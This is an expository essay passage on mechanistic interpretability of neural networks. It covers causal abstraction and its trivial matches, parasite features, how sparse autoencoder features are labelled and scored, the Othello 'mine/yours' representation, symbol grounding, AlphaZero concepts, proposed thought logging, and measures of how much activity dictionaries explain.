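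We can define a new variable, B₂, that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ. B₂ always records whether the second pair matches. D₂ can be recovered from D₁ and B₂, so this is a legitimate map. When the first pair matches and the second doesn't, D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0 and B₂ = 0. We change D₁ to 0, as if the first pair didn't match, keep B₂ at 0, and translate back. Since B₂ = 0 means that D₁ and D₂ differ, D₂ becomes 1, and the circuit outputs yes. The algorithm with a separate comparison step predicts the same output, and the circuit passes every other swap as well, but the comparison took place in the map.

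Sutter and colleagues prove that something similar is possible almost everywhere. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- No layer produces identical activations for two different inputs.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
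- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can then identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and pick activations that the later layers will turn into the algorithm's answer. The first four assumptions are mild, though they may fail in some networks. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one.

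Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a good model continues with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a sufficiently complex map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task. So the matching worked even when the theorem's last assumption didn't hold.

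These results revive a debate in philosophy. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary physical object can be described as running any program of a certain simple type, because we can pair the object's successive states with the program's. John Searle made a similar argument a few years later. David Chalmers answered that a real implementation needs parts that correspond to the program's parts and affect one another in the same way, including in situations that don't arise. An interchange intervention tests this kind of requirement, and the random networks still passed. So requiring the right behaviour in hypothetical situations doesn't rule out trivial matches if the map can be as complicated as we like.

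Unlike Putnam's pairing of states, which was a thought experiment, a trained map is a definite object, so anyone can measure its size and look for cases where it fails.

### Many explanations for nine numbers

Simple maps can cause trouble too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used very simple maps and networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, which makes nine numbers in all. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. We can build this from simpler logic gates in many ways. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1.

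The researchers first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total, to treat each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where every swap had the predicted result. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

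Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

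These counts probably overstate the problem for larger tasks. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are only sixteen pairs to swap between. Many wrong explanations will pass so few tests. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network with spare units might contain two copies. It is harder to dismiss a network that perfectly matches two different algorithms. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

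Some differences between explanations don't matter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups together alignments that lead to the same interpretation, so that researchers can count interpretations instead of alignments. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that if each concept occupies its own block of numbers, we can recode the numbers within each block in any reversible way, and move the blocks to new positions, without disturbing any causal abstraction built on them. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction. The map from D₂ to B₂ is one of these changes, because it mixes two blocks. The theorem assumes the blocks are already known, but in a trained network researchers still have to find them.

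Méloux and colleagues also consider whether anyone needs a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to correct a network's answers may be content with any explanation that lets her do so. But uniqueness matters to someone asking whether the network has a symbol for S, because only one of two equally successful explanations may include such a symbol.

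### Restricting the map

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. Their theorem doesn't apply if the map must be linear, and their experiments give some support to this restriction. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most complex maps matched the algorithm at every stage of training, including the start, when its weights were still random. Linear maps did well only as the model learned the task. This suggests comparing how complex a map must be to match the algorithm in a trained network and in a random one.

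But someone still has to decide how much complexity is too much, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do that. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be. Restricting the map also assumes that networks store information linearly, which is something an investigator might want to test. Méloux and colleagues found that a preference for simplicity could not single out one explanation even among their tiny circuits.

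*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) replaces some of a network's parts and uses the other activations, unchanged, as the variables of the simplified version. It has no learned map that could perform part of the computation attributed to the network. But the result is a smaller network rather than an algorithm in human terms, and people still have to interpret its variables.

In November 2026, some of the researchers behind the original theorem showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that even linear maps can mislead. They imagine a language model that matches verbs to their subjects correctly, then add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female. The unit isn't connected to anything later in the model, so it can't affect the output. Suppose this unit is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the model produces "is" when a second number is negative and "are"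 when it is positive. If the second number is −1 for a single person, the state is (−3, −1) for a sentence about one man and (3, −1) for a sentence about one woman.

If a researcher swaps only the unit for gender, the model's output doesn't change. But a rotation also lets her swap the amount along the diagonal between the two numbers. Moving that amount from the woman's sentence to the man's changes (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model now outputs "are". The swap has used a difference in gender to push the state in a direction that controls number. As a result, the model appears to use the subject's gender to choose a plural verb, which no competent model of English does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

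They then found such features in real models. In Pythia 1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a feature that seemed to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. That feature is implausible, but they also found a plausible one in Llama 3.1 8B. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model does the same, then replacing its "carry" state with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. No variable that worked this way had been found with rotations, but they found one with the more flexible map.

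To see what they had found with the map, the researchers moved the model's state around the two-dimensional plane that the map used. One direction in the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving the state in a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. In a genuine feature for singular and plural subjects, by contrast, the direction that separated the sentences also helped control the verb. When the researchers removed the whole plane from the model's state, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly relied on the supposed carry feature.

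Another reply to the theorem is that a good map should work on inputs it wasn't trained on, and this test does catch some bad maps. Sutter and colleagues' complex map had low accuracy on sentences with names it hadn't been trained on. A map that had found how the model represents the giver should have worked for any name. But new examples of the same kind are a weaker test. The parasite features passed on held-out sentences and sums because the geometry they rely on is the same for all of them. Generalization is convincing only when the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that would expose the suspected shortcut.

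A successful swap shows that a state can control the output, while removing a feature tests whether the network needs it for its ordinary work. Nanda and colleagues' network clearly needed the ten directions. Removing the carry feature from Llama reduced accuracy only slightly, but this doesn't prove that the feature is unused, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

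## What a recovered feature stands for

Researchers can find a feature, learn how it combines with others and confirm that later layers use it, and still be wrong about what it stands for. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responds weakly to other bridges and to monuments. It might stand for that one bridge, or for famous landmarks in general, weighted heavily toward this one. Anthropic's experiment amplifying the feature doesn't show which, because the strongest association could dominate the model's answers in either case.

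### How features get their labels

A sparse autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or, more often now, a language model has to label each one from the texts that activate it most. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes a typical instruction, which is to describe the pattern the texts share in one or two specific sentences, or to say so if the pattern is unclear. The label depends partly on which texts the model is given. In one experiment, the researchers drew ten texts at random from the hundred that most activated a feature, asked for a label, and repeated this until they had five labels for the same feature. They conclude that choices in the labelling procedure account for most of the variation in label scores.

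Researchers score a label by having another language model use it to predict where the feature is active. The scoring model may pick out the texts that activate the feature, judge whether marked words fit the label (a test called fuzzing), or estimate the feature's activation word by word.

A label can pass such a test and still describe only a small part of what the feature does. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 words. The 100 that activate it most strongly refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the other 900 refer to toll roads, steel cables and San Francisco. A language model given only the top ten will produce the label "the Golden Gate Bridge". If the test also uses only strong examples, the label will score perfectly, even though it is wrong for 90 percent of the words that activate the feature. The weak activations may matter less to later layers, but that would need to be checked.

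A better test samples from a feature's whole range of activations. In the one described in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model sees up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. The scoring model then has to distinguish up to 50 active examples, again from the whole range, from 50 inactive ones. In a harder version, the inactive examples are texts that activate a similar feature, so a label like "something about bridges" is no longer specific enough. Two language models from different companies each write labels and test the other's.

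These tests can miss the opposite failure, in which a label fits every text that activates the feature, but the feature stays inactive on other texts that fit the label. The item for words starting with L that skips "lion" has this problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this failure by having a language model write new texts that should activate a feature. Eight features in the study had label scores above 0.9 but were active on none of the new texts. For three of them, the new texts may be at fault, because they began with the words meant to activate the feature.

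The scoring can also go wrong. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 random features of GPT-2, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features. The software that prepared the tests had cropped 91.3 percent of the activating texts to put the most active word exactly in the middle. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle word is marked therefore reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label, where guessing gives 0.5. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838.

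The language models evidently didn't fully exploit the shortcut, or they would have done better. But we can't tell how much of their 0.838 came from the labels. Chen then cut passages at random positions, which removes the shortcut, and had a different scoring model predict activations word by word. Over 49 features, its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. So the labels contain real information. But a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11 percent of the variation, so this method could not predict most of what these features did from their labels.

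A label can predict a feature's activity perfectly and still suggest the wrong kind of content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. Likewise, the feature may help cause the model's flattery without standing for flattery the way the bridge item seems to stand for a bridge.

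### Whose disc is it?

The best-known case of a wrong first guess comes from the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, in order, with no rules or description of the board, and had to predict the next one. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On games with that opening,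 the new copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network by training a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20 percent of the time even on the best layer, which was not much better than probes on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer of units were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time. This suggested that the network represented black and white discs in a code too complicated for any single direction to capture.

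The researchers also showed that the network used this code. They changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Later that year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg examined the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the probes were more than 99 percent accurate in the later layers. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the network's internal state by pushing that state along a single direction.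 The network's predictions changed to match about as well as in the earlier experiments.

A little arithmetic shows why a simple code had looked complicated. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, with 1 for black and −1 for white:

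| About to move | Owner of the disc | t | m | t × m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Mine | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + c, and report black when the total is positive. The two rows for black discs give totals of a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The totals for the two white-disc rows also add up to 2c, so c would also have to be negative, and no weights can work for all four rows. A probe with an extra layer can do the multiplication, and Li and colleagues' probes apparently learned to do so.

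The linear probes for colour still classified about 80 percent of squares correctly because they could detect empty ones. Nearly half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that identified these and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 74 percent.

Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" is useful because the network predicts both players' moves, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when the discs are described from the moving player's side. With black and white, the network would need a version of the rule for each colour.

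Li and colleagues' interventions worked despite the wrong description because, on any single turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner. Telling the two descriptions apart requires comparing turns. For example, a direction that makes a disc black when black is about to move can be tested when white is about to move. It should still make the disc black if it stands for "black". If it stands for "mine", meaning the player about to move, it should make the disc white, and the network should predict different moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's directions stand for "mine" whoever is moving.

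So people could read the network's code with a weighted sum, but the first investigators missed this because they had probed for colours. Someone who stopped at their results would have had an accurate probe and a successful intervention, but a mistaken idea of how the network divides up the board.

### Information, use and error

What the later layers do depends on who owns each disc and, on a given turn, on the disc's colour. It also always depends on the list of moves, which determines both. By Newell's definition of designation, the network's state designates all three, so the definition doesn't settle whether a feature stands for "black" or "mine".

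Many theories that define representation by correlation leave it unclear which of several correlated things a state represents. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Neuroscientists usually call them edge detectors, but the cells' activity carries information about the patches as well as about any edge that causes them. Information also can't explain mistakes. Someone wearing prism glasses may reach to the left for an object that is on the right. Her visual system carries as much information about the object as before, because the prisms shift everything in a regular way, but she is wrong about where it is.

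Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for representation that philosophers widely accept in some form, and a way to test each in a network. A layer's activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if they carry information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

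Harding's information criterion requires a probe that predicts the property on new inputs. A single vector can't meet this criterion, because a state carries information only if the network could have been in other states. Newell's definition is about one pattern at a time, but his requirement that a process depend on something that could have been different implies the same idea.

To test whether a network uses the information in a vector, Harding proposes an intervention that removes that information while leaving other properties alone. The network should then do worse in the expected way. For example, a model that continues "the man with the children" might initially give "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the intervention removed only the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should now give each verb about 50 percent. If the model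 switched to "was" instead, the intervention would have changed something else.

Information and use together come close to designation. Harding's version is stricter because it requires the network to depend on the information about this property in particular. Harding acknowledges that it is also harder to carry out. The researcher would have to hide the information from every probe the later layers might resemble and check that the change affected no other property, but she can test only a few probes and properties. Where two properties nearly always occur together, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

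Newell's definition has nothing that corresponds to misrepresentation. Suppose a feature in an image model is active on 95 photographs of dogs and 5 of foxes at dusk. If we label it "dogs", it is wrong five times, but if we label it "dogs, and foxes at dusk", it is never wrong. If a feature stood for whatever reliably activates it, the longer label would always be better, and no feature could make a mistake. But then we couldn't explain why the model captions a picture of a fox "a dog on a lawn". We want to say that it mistook the fox for a dog, which is possible only if the feature stands for dogs even when a fox activates it. A state that can't be wrong about dogs therefore doesn't denote dogs, and only indicates that one of its usual causes has occurred.

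Harding's test for error is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. In one of the paper's imaginary cases, a language model wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, with other properties unchanged. If the model now labels the sentence grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

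What counts as an improvement depends on the task. The feature's activation for the fox is an error if the image model is meant to name animals, but it may be correct if the model is meant to warn a farmer about anything that might chase sheep. Harding lets the researcher specify the task, so what a feature denotes depends on that choice. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account should avoid such relativity. It also leaves misrepresentation out of its own conditions, arguing that calling a state correct or incorrect doesn't by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails. Chalmers treats the possibility of error mainly as a standard that any good theory has to meet, rather than as a way to work out what a state stands for. Even on his view, a labelling method is flawed if it never allows for a mistake by the network.

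### From the dictionary to the world

The Othello network was trained on lists of squares produced by a program, without access to a board or discs. This raises the question of whether its states can stand for discs at all, or whether people add that meaning when they interpret the network.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this question about symbolic programs in 1990 and named it the symbol grounding problem. He compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters leads only to more characters, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they stand for, such as a horse. People who already read Chinese can interpret the dictionary, but they supply the meaning themselves.

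Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, proposes connecting the most basic symbols to the senses. A neural network, or another system that can learn categories, would find what images of horses have in common and attach the name "horse" to them. Once the system also had "stripes", it could learn "zebra" from a description, as a horse with stripes. It could even have a grounded symbol for something nobody can observe, such as a horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it. Harnad's eventual goal is a robot that can do everything people do with words and with the things the words refer to. He warns that grounding is not the same as meaning, and that even this robot's symbols might have no meaning for it.

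Harnad thinks error is a practical matter. Suppose, for example, that foragers live on mushrooms, some of which are poisonous. They are wrong when they eat one that makes them sick, or when they go hungry beside one they could have eaten. They learn from these consequences to sort mushrooms better, and no one has to know what a mushroom really is for this to happen.

Touretzky replied that none of this helps anyone understand symbols. He asked how a mind might represent "What if the dog had wanted to chase a red ball?", which involves grammar, another creature's wishes and an event that didn't happen. Researchers had worked on these problems for decades, and their failure to connect "dog", "red" and "ball" to a camera had not noticeably held them back. People also use many words in ways that have little to do with the senses. In daily conversation "heart" is nearly always a metaphor, and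 recognising the organ doesn't help anyone understand "the heart of the argument". He argued that cognitive science needs only for observers to be able to assign meanings to a system's symbols and find that its computations make sense. Harnad answered that this is a reasonable goal for someone building useful machines, but not for someone explaining thought, which has its meaning whether or not anyone interprets it.

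Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about language models, whose vectors come from text and lead to more text. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: a representation's links to the senses, to other words, to a database, to what a conversation partner means, and to the thing it represents. They argue that only the last solves Harnad's problem, because the others connect one representation to another. They therefore reject Harnad's own solution, which relies on links to the senses, because sensory images also need a connection to the world.

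On one account, a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. Language models can meet the first requirement indirectly, because they train on text about dogs written by people who deal with dogs. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similar way. The clearest case of selection is the extra training that makes chatbots more accurate. If training preserves a state because it helps the model give true answers about dogs, the state has the function of tracking dogs, and it is in error when it fails to track them. On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body for its states to refer to things in the world, and having one wouldn't be enough.

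In a later post about the published version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively extend the argument to models that only predict text, particularly in formal domains such as board games. A model that has to predict legal moves may develop states that track the board because tracking it improves its predictions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the link to the world is the kind of grounding that matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, pointed out that engineers also tune a heating system's controller until its internal states guide it successfully, and asked what the difference is.

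Much of this debate makes no difference to someone reading a network. Harnad writes that symbols would be ungrounded even if only one interpretation of them were possible, whereas an interpretability researcher mostly wants to know which interpretation is right. Two people could agree that the Othello network's directions mean "mine" and "yours", and agree about the result of every possible intervention, but disagree about whether those meanings belong to the network or to its observers. Harding sets the grounding problem aside for a similar reason. Even if we knew that models can represent the world, we would still have to find out which parts of it they represent.

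Touretzky is therefore right that interpretability doesn't have to wait for a theory of intrinsic meaning. But his own standard is too loose for interpretability, because an observer who describes the Othello network in terms of black and white will also find that its computations make sense on every turn.

Two other parts of the grounding debate do bear on interpretability. The first is whether a feature depends on a thing or only on the word for it. Researchers can test this with a description of a dog that never uses the word "dog", which should activate a feature for dogs but not a feature for the word. The second is the role of training. When two labels fit a feature equally well, knowing what training rewarded may help researchers decide between them, because it gives a standard of error that they didn't choose. This only partly helps with language models, which first learn to predict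 text and are then trained further with different goals.

### Concepts without names

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have content that doesn't match human concepts at all. If so, a one- or two-sentence English label will be wrong however carefully someone writes it.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became far stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries possible continuations.

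The researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it considered worse. They looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, that satisfied

v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻

at each step, where h⁺ is the network's activation vector in the preferred continuation and h⁻ is the one in the worse continuation. Such a vector points towards something that AlphaZero's choice had more of. Nobody had to name it or supply labelled examples.

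Most vectors found this way could be uninteresting, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept if this version became better at choosing the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind. They then checked whether the concept was new to people by testing whether its vector was easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from its activations on games between strong human players.

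Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated several of the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations in those positions, without any explanation in words. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's preferred moves more often in the new positions than in the original ones.

Four players and a few dozen positions are weak evidence about the size of the effect. Every player received the lessons, so there is no comparison with players who simply practised. The grandmasters may have learned something about AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. The experiment with the weaker network supports the researchers' interpretation more directly, because they could repeat it for many concepts and check the results automatically.

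If the researchers are right, the grandmasters learned part of what a vector stands for before anyone had a word for it. No label score would detect that understanding. It is also limited, because a player who chooses the right move may not be able to tell an engineer what the vector denotes or when it will cause the network to err. Such lessons are also unusually easy in chess, which has experts to teach and a clear standard for a good move.

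### From concepts to beliefs and goals

A complete and accurate list of a network's concepts would still leave out much of what people want to know. Chalmers points out that a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, consider what would follow if one did, or have one as a goal.

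Chalmers therefore proposes that researchers try to recover propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. His long-term aim is thought logging, in which a system takes the full computational description of an AI and lists its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move wins, the new goal of making that move, and then the move.

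In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis imagined a similar task, in which someone knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing else about him in particular, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Interpreting an artificial network turns this thought experiment into a practical task.

Existing methods recover some propositions. Chalmers counts the Othello probes among these methods, since "there is a black disc on this square" can be true or false. He also describes work from 2024 by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who built on the binding IDs that link a shape to its colour. One of their probes finds names in a model's activations, another finds countries, and a third detects which name goes with which country. The researchers can assemble the results into a list of propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy", without training a new probe for each combination.

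Another method changes a stored fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues located the activations that mattered most when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited the weights there so that the model completed the sentence with "Rome". The edited model also gave Rome as the destination for people who wanted to see the tower. But later work found that the change was fragile. An edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when it was given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". It is therefore hard to say that such a model simply believes the tower is in Rome.

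Chalmers discusses further difficulties. A log could never be complete, because anything that believes one proposition arguably also believes endless others that follow from it, such as "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese". Researchers could instead record just the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. Some models also answer the same question differently when the wording changes, and may have no stable belief to record. And some propositions may have no equivalent in any human language, so the log would need a new notation. AlphaZero's concepts could easily be parts of such propositions.

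Chalmers answers a further objection, that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs, by using a broader notion of an attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching a target temperature. Researchers can study such states without first deciding whether the system thinks.

Many philosophers also hold that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person on a distant planet is in the same internal state as someone on Earth who is thinking about water, but is thinking about a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Two such cases would look the same in a log based only on a network's activations. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment where they are available, and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid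 around here", which are good enough for most purposes.

Checking entries about goals may be the hardest problem. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs about an Othello board because they can work out from the moves where the discs are. To train one for goals, they would need examples in which they already knew what the model was trying to do. They can tell a model to pursue a goal and train a probe on the result, but the probe may detect only the instruction in the text, and may miss a goal that the model acquired in some other way.

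## How much of a network's activity can be described this way

Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the Othello board and the movable adjectives in GPT-OSS by looking for readable structure. A network could contain thousands of such parts while most of its activity remained unexplained, so it also matters how much of that activity the readable parts cover.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies a direction in each layer's activations for every word in Claude's vocabulary. On average over many prompts, activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either next or later in the text. Only a few dozen of these directions are strongly active at any moment. Anthropic calls the patterns they form the J-space, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

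Some tasks depend heavily on this small part of the activity. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. This is close to Newell's idea of a symbol as an address, since several processes use the same pattern to retrieve different things. When the researchers removed the J-space, Claude's success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

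But Claude still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In one experiment, the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so the network evidently also encodes the language outside the J-space.

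Some of the other nine tenths of the activity may be readable too, because the method detects only directions tied to words. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, notes that the method misses many concepts that take more than one token to write, and that its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

### Measuring what is missing

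For a dictionary of features, the usual measure of coverage is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

As before, x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the vector x, and x̄ is the average of all the vectors. A dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0.

This measure gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, but later layers may depend on a direction in which they vary very little. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 3 for formal text and −3 for informal text, and the second is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. If all four combinations are equally common, the first unit has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The later layers use only the second unit, which lets them always choose correctly between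 "are" and "is".

| What the dictionary reproduces | Variance explained | Correct verbs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Only formality | 90% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Only singular or plural | 10% | 100% | 0 |

A dictionary that misses the second unit always sets it to its average, 0, so the later layers can do no better than chance. Their loss rises from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the dictionary explains 90 percent of the variance.

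Researchers can measure this damage by putting the reconstruction in place of the original activations and running the rest of the network. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a common way of putting the result on a scale:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_dictionary) / (L₀ − L_original)

L₀ is the loss when every activation in the layer is set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, 0 means it is no better than setting the activations to zero, and a negative score means it is worse. In the example, the dictionary that reproduces only formality recovers none of the loss.

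This scale can also make a dictionary look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero usually ruins a model. If the loss is 3 originally, 12 with the layer set to zero and 3.5 with the dictionary, the dictionary recovers 94 percent of the loss. But the rise of 0.5 means the model typically assigns the correct next token only about 61 percent of the probability it assigned before.

In real models too, one measure can improve while the other barely changes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for the Qwen3 family of language models. Doubling the number of active items from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained, but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained 79 percent of the variance,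 close to the 85 percent explained by fully trained ones.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a few activations in many language models are so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance in a layer. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9 percent, so the dictionaries in the experiment could explain 99.96 percent of the total variance while leaving 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the direction before training and restoring it afterwards reduced the unexplained share by about a third, but it was still more than a fifth.

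### What dictionaries leave out

The unexplained part might consist of rare concepts that a larger dictionary would include. To find out, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vectors, x − x̂, of hundreds of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activations could typically predict about half of the error vector. Linear probes predicted the size of the error even better, explaining between 70 and 95 percent of its variation.

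The predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, as expected if it contains features that small dictionaries have no room for. In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active items, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the unpredictable part alone, the reconstructions were poorer and the items less interpretable. The network still seems to use this part, because leaving it out raised the loss in proportion to its size.

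If the trend continues, larger dictionaries will never remove this part of the error. Some of it comes from the method, since Engels and colleagues reduced it slightly by searching harder for the best combination of items, and more by using the dictionaries of earlier layers. Some may also come from structure that a list of separate directions doesn't describe well.

### Seven days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) describes structure of this kind. In language models, the vectors for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those for the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. This is modular addition, the task Nanda and colleagues studied, but the sums wrap around at 7 instead of 113.

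A dictionary with one item for each day could rebuild all seven vectors perfectly, and so explain all of their variance. But the list of items would not include the order of the days, which is what makes the circle useful for arithmetic.

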